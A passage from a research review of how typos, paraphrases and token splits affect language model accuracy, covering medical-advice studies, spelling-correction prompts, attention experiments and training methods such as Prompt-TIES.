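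Claude's results may show the same problem. The three word-level edits used in the reasoning test lowered Claude's score by an average of 5.1 points in the main results, but by only 2.8 in the reasoning test when it answered without step-by-step reasoning. The reasoning test excluded questions for which the program couldn't find an answer. It also pooled all the questions, so large benchmarks counted for more, and we can't tell how much each of these two differences contributed to the gap. Claude still lost 2.8 points when unreadable answers were excluded, so typos do make it choose wrong answers.

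In other cases, the model fails because it copies the edits into its output. On HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, word-level edits lowered Qwen3 32B's score from 37.2% to 0.9%. The model copied damaged spellings into its code, such as "numbe r" for "number", so programs failed even when their logic was sound. The user still gets a broken program, but this is a different failure from misunderstanding the task. Zheng and colleagues saw similar imitation when untuned models continued oddly split text.

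### Medical questions

Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, edited patients' messages and asked four models, including GPT-4, for advice. The models changed their advice on whether to manage the problem at home 7.0 percentage points more often when the messages had typos, and 6.4 points more often when they had extra spaces. Extra spaces also made the models more likely to recommend less care. Typos had a smaller effect of this kind, which was within the margin of error for advice on managing the problem at home.

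Swapping the patient's gender changed the same advice by 7.8 points, only slightly more than typos did. Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared gender swaps with paraphrases. If the same edit affects some groups more than others, that is better evidence of bias. With extra spaces in the text, the models made about 7% more errors for female patients than for male patients.

Joshi, Mehta and colleagues (2026) reached a more reassuring conclusion in *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications*. They tested three models on three tasks with typos, words that sound alike and missing words. Performance was stable or better in 151 of 270 comparisons, but it got worse in the other 119 (44%), and the count doesn't distinguish small losses from dangerous ones. Missing words did the most harm and typos the least, as we would expect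 if models can often rebuild a misspelled word but not a missing one.

The two studies also used different tasks. In two of Joshi and colleagues' tasks, the model sorted a whole text into one of two or three categories, so when one word was misspelled, the rest of the text usually held plenty of other clues. The other study tested advice to patients, which can depend on a single symptom.

*Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models* (2026) describes a more recent program that turns doctors' questions into database searches. Using lower case, brand names or abbreviations changed its accuracy by between −0.3 and +1.3 points, but typos in a clinical term lowered it by 5.9 points. The search often has to find that term, and the rest of the question may not be enough to identify it.

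### Correcting the prompt first

If typos do harm because a model can't recover the intended word, correcting the spelling first should help. Mu, Chu and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of Prompting*, tested a two-stage method. They gave a model pairs of damaged and clean questions and had it write an instruction for correcting such damage. They then had it write a second instruction for solving the corrected questions. The table shows average accuracy on six sets of maths problems. An ordinary prompt scored 84.3% on the clean questions.

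| Damage to the question | Ordinary prompt | Step-by-step reasoning | Correction and guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong or shuffled letters | 77.5 | 80.2 | 82.2 |
| Lookalike characters | 76.0 | 80.8 | 82.3 |
| Words that sound alike | 72.2 | 79.0 | 81.7 |
| Words out of order | 78.4 | 79.9 | 80.2 |
| Irrelevant information | 58.9 | 58.4 | 74.0 |

For wrong or shuffled letters, the method seems to recover 4.7 of the 6.8 points lost. But its second stage can improve the model's reasoning even when there is nothing to correct. On one set of problems, the method scored 95.0% with damaged letters, while the ordinary prompt scored 90.5% with clean ones. Step-by-step reasoning without a separate correction stage recovered 2.7 points, so the fairer estimate of the benefit of separate correction is the remaining two points. Mu and colleagues' results therefore only modestly support the idea that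 models fail because they don't recover the intended words.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues got much worse results from correction. They tested several remedies on Llama 3.1 8B, using 100 questions for each combination of dataset and typo. They report the share of lost accuracy that each remedy recovered, which turns small changes into large percentages, so the results below are converted back into numbers of questions. BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions about a passage.

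| Change in correct answers | BoolQ, wrong keys | BoolQ, swapped letters | GSM8K, wrong keys | GSM8K, swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos alone | −10 | −10 | −16 | −14 |
| Then a spelling checker | +3 | −1 | +2 | −4 |
| Then a prompt that allows for typos | −15 | −8 | −4 | −7 |
| Then a rewrite by the same model | −60 | −62 | +8 | 0 |

The spelling checker had no clear effect, since a change of a few questions could be chance. Rewriting cut accuracy on BoolQ to 13% or less, although guessing would give about 50%. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues explain that the model rewrote parts of the passage that the question depended on. But a wrong passage alone should rarely push accuracy so far below guessing, so the model probably also stopped answering "yes" or "no". We can therefore learn little from this result about whether accurate spelling would help.

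Typos lowered scores on the GSM8K maths questions by about 20 points, and in a separate test, having a much larger model rewrite the questions recovered none of that loss. This is probably because some typos changed the numbers, which a spelling checker can't detect. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues found that when swapped letters or digits affected a number, the models went from right to wrong 77% of the time, compared with 33% otherwise.

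This probably explains much of the disagreement with Mu and colleagues, who told the model that damaged their questions to keep them understandable and preserve the answer. Correction can help only when the rest of the prompt still identifies the intended word.

Another experiment supports this distinction. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues took maths problems with an irrelevant sentence added, then misspelled either the relevant text or an equal length of the irrelevant text. Typos in the relevant text lowered scores by 21.0 points. Typos in the irrelevant text lowered them by 2.5 points, a drop that could be chance. Odd tokens therefore do little harm merely by being in the prompt.

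Neither study tested correction on typos that had been found by searching for edits that fool another model. Mu and colleagues had a language model write the edits, and Zhu, Zhang and colleagues placed theirs at random.

### Redirecting attention

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues also tested the idea that typos do harm by drawing attention away from the important words. They ran four models on clean and misspelled maths problems, then imposed the attention pattern from the clean run on the misspelled one. Accuracy clearly fell in three of the four models, whereas it should have risen if misdirected attention were the main problem.

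Restoring only the starting lists of numbers that represent the misspelled words clearly helped only Llama, recovering 56% of the loss. Restoring both these lists and the attention pattern recovered between 45% and 71% of the loss in Llama, Mistral and Gemma, but not in Qwen. Some of that recovery was inevitable, because restoring both brings the model close to reading the clean prompt. Restoring only the attention pattern failed, and this result is more useful. Attending to the right place doesn't help a model if the word there is still wrong, so misdirected attention can't be a complete explanation.

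### Asking in several wordings

Sadrieh reviews methods that ask a question in several wordings and combine the answers. This helps if the model is right more often than not and its errors on different wordings are fairly independent. With five wordings and fully independent errors, a majority vote is right 84% of the time if the model has a 70% chance of answering each wording correctly, but only 32% of the time if that chance is 40%.

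The method also multiplies the computation needed, and it leaves the model as sensitive as before. It should work best against chance effects on borderline questions. It wouldn't help much against a typo in a crucial name if every new wording repeated the typo.

### Training on many wordings

Developers can also train a model on many wordings of the same instruction. If a model is sensitive because it has learned to associate tasks with particular phrases, this should weaken the association. Sadrieh compared several such methods on four models from two families. Simply adding more wordings to the training data gave the highest accuracy but didn't reliably make answers to individual questions more consistent.

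Sadrieh suggests that this is because different wordings pull the model in different directions. Training changes each of a model's adjustable numbers, or parameters, according to a gradient. For 57% of the parameters, at least two wordings called for opposite changes, and averaging the gradients cancelled about a fifth of their size. But three wordings with random directions would conflict on 75% of parameters, so these wordings must mostly have agreed, which fits Sadrieh's finding that their gradients were fairly similar overall.

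The proposed remedy, Prompt-TIES, adapts a method for merging separately trained models. For each parameter, it works as follows:

1. Discard the smallest changes.
2. Find the direction that the majority of the remaining changes favour.
3. Average only the changes in that direction.

Suppose the changes for three wordings are +0.6, +0.4 and −0.4, and none is small enough to discard. The ordinary average is +0.2, while Prompt-TIES gives +0.5. A second method, Prompt-DARE, discards changes at random instead of by size and enlarges the rest to compensate.

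When Sadrieh trained all of a model's parameters, these methods nearly halved the variance between wordings of the same question, with little loss of accuracy. This suggests that sensitivity isn't inherent to language models and comes partly from how training combines different wordings. It doesn't show that conflicting gradients cause sensitivity in ordinary models, because the methods change the size of the training steps as well as their direction. Two other approaches, which rewarded a model for giving similar answers or having similar representations for different wordings, didn't generalize well to new tasks.

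Sadrieh also found that 54% of the variability in individual results came from how particular wordings interacted with particular questions. No template was consistently bad, and one that fails on one question may work well on the next. Cao and colleagues similarly found that models hardly agree on which paraphrases are worst, although Sadrieh's result concerns differences between questions. Sadrieh's result gives little reason to expect a bad instruction template to transfer strongly. The thesis tested new wordings of instructions, not typos in questions or prompts found by searching against another model.

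### Training on many token splits

Training on varied wordings wouldn't necessarily teach a model to read "object ve". A more direct approach would be to vary how the tokenizer splits correctly spelled words during training, by randomly skipping some of its usual joins. The model would then see "young" as "you" and "ng" or as "y" and "oung", and could learn that the different splits all mean the same thing. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues recommend changes at this stage, including using byte-level models, but didn't test them.

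Their other results suggest that varied splits would solve only part of the problem. They gave Llama 3.3 70B maths problems with errors typical of scanned text. These errors split words into more pieces than swapped letters did, but lowered accuracy only from 95% to 91%, while swapped letters lowered it to 79%. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues think the model had seen the pieces from scanning errors before. Scanning errors may also do less harm because they often leave a number readable, as when the letter O replaces a zero, while swapping digits changes the number.

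Training a model on varied splits of words would therefore help test the tokenizer explanation. If typos do most of their harm by splitting words into unfamiliar pieces, the trained model should make fewer errors on typos that leave the word recognisable, including typos found on another model. It should do no better on typos that change a number or remove a name.
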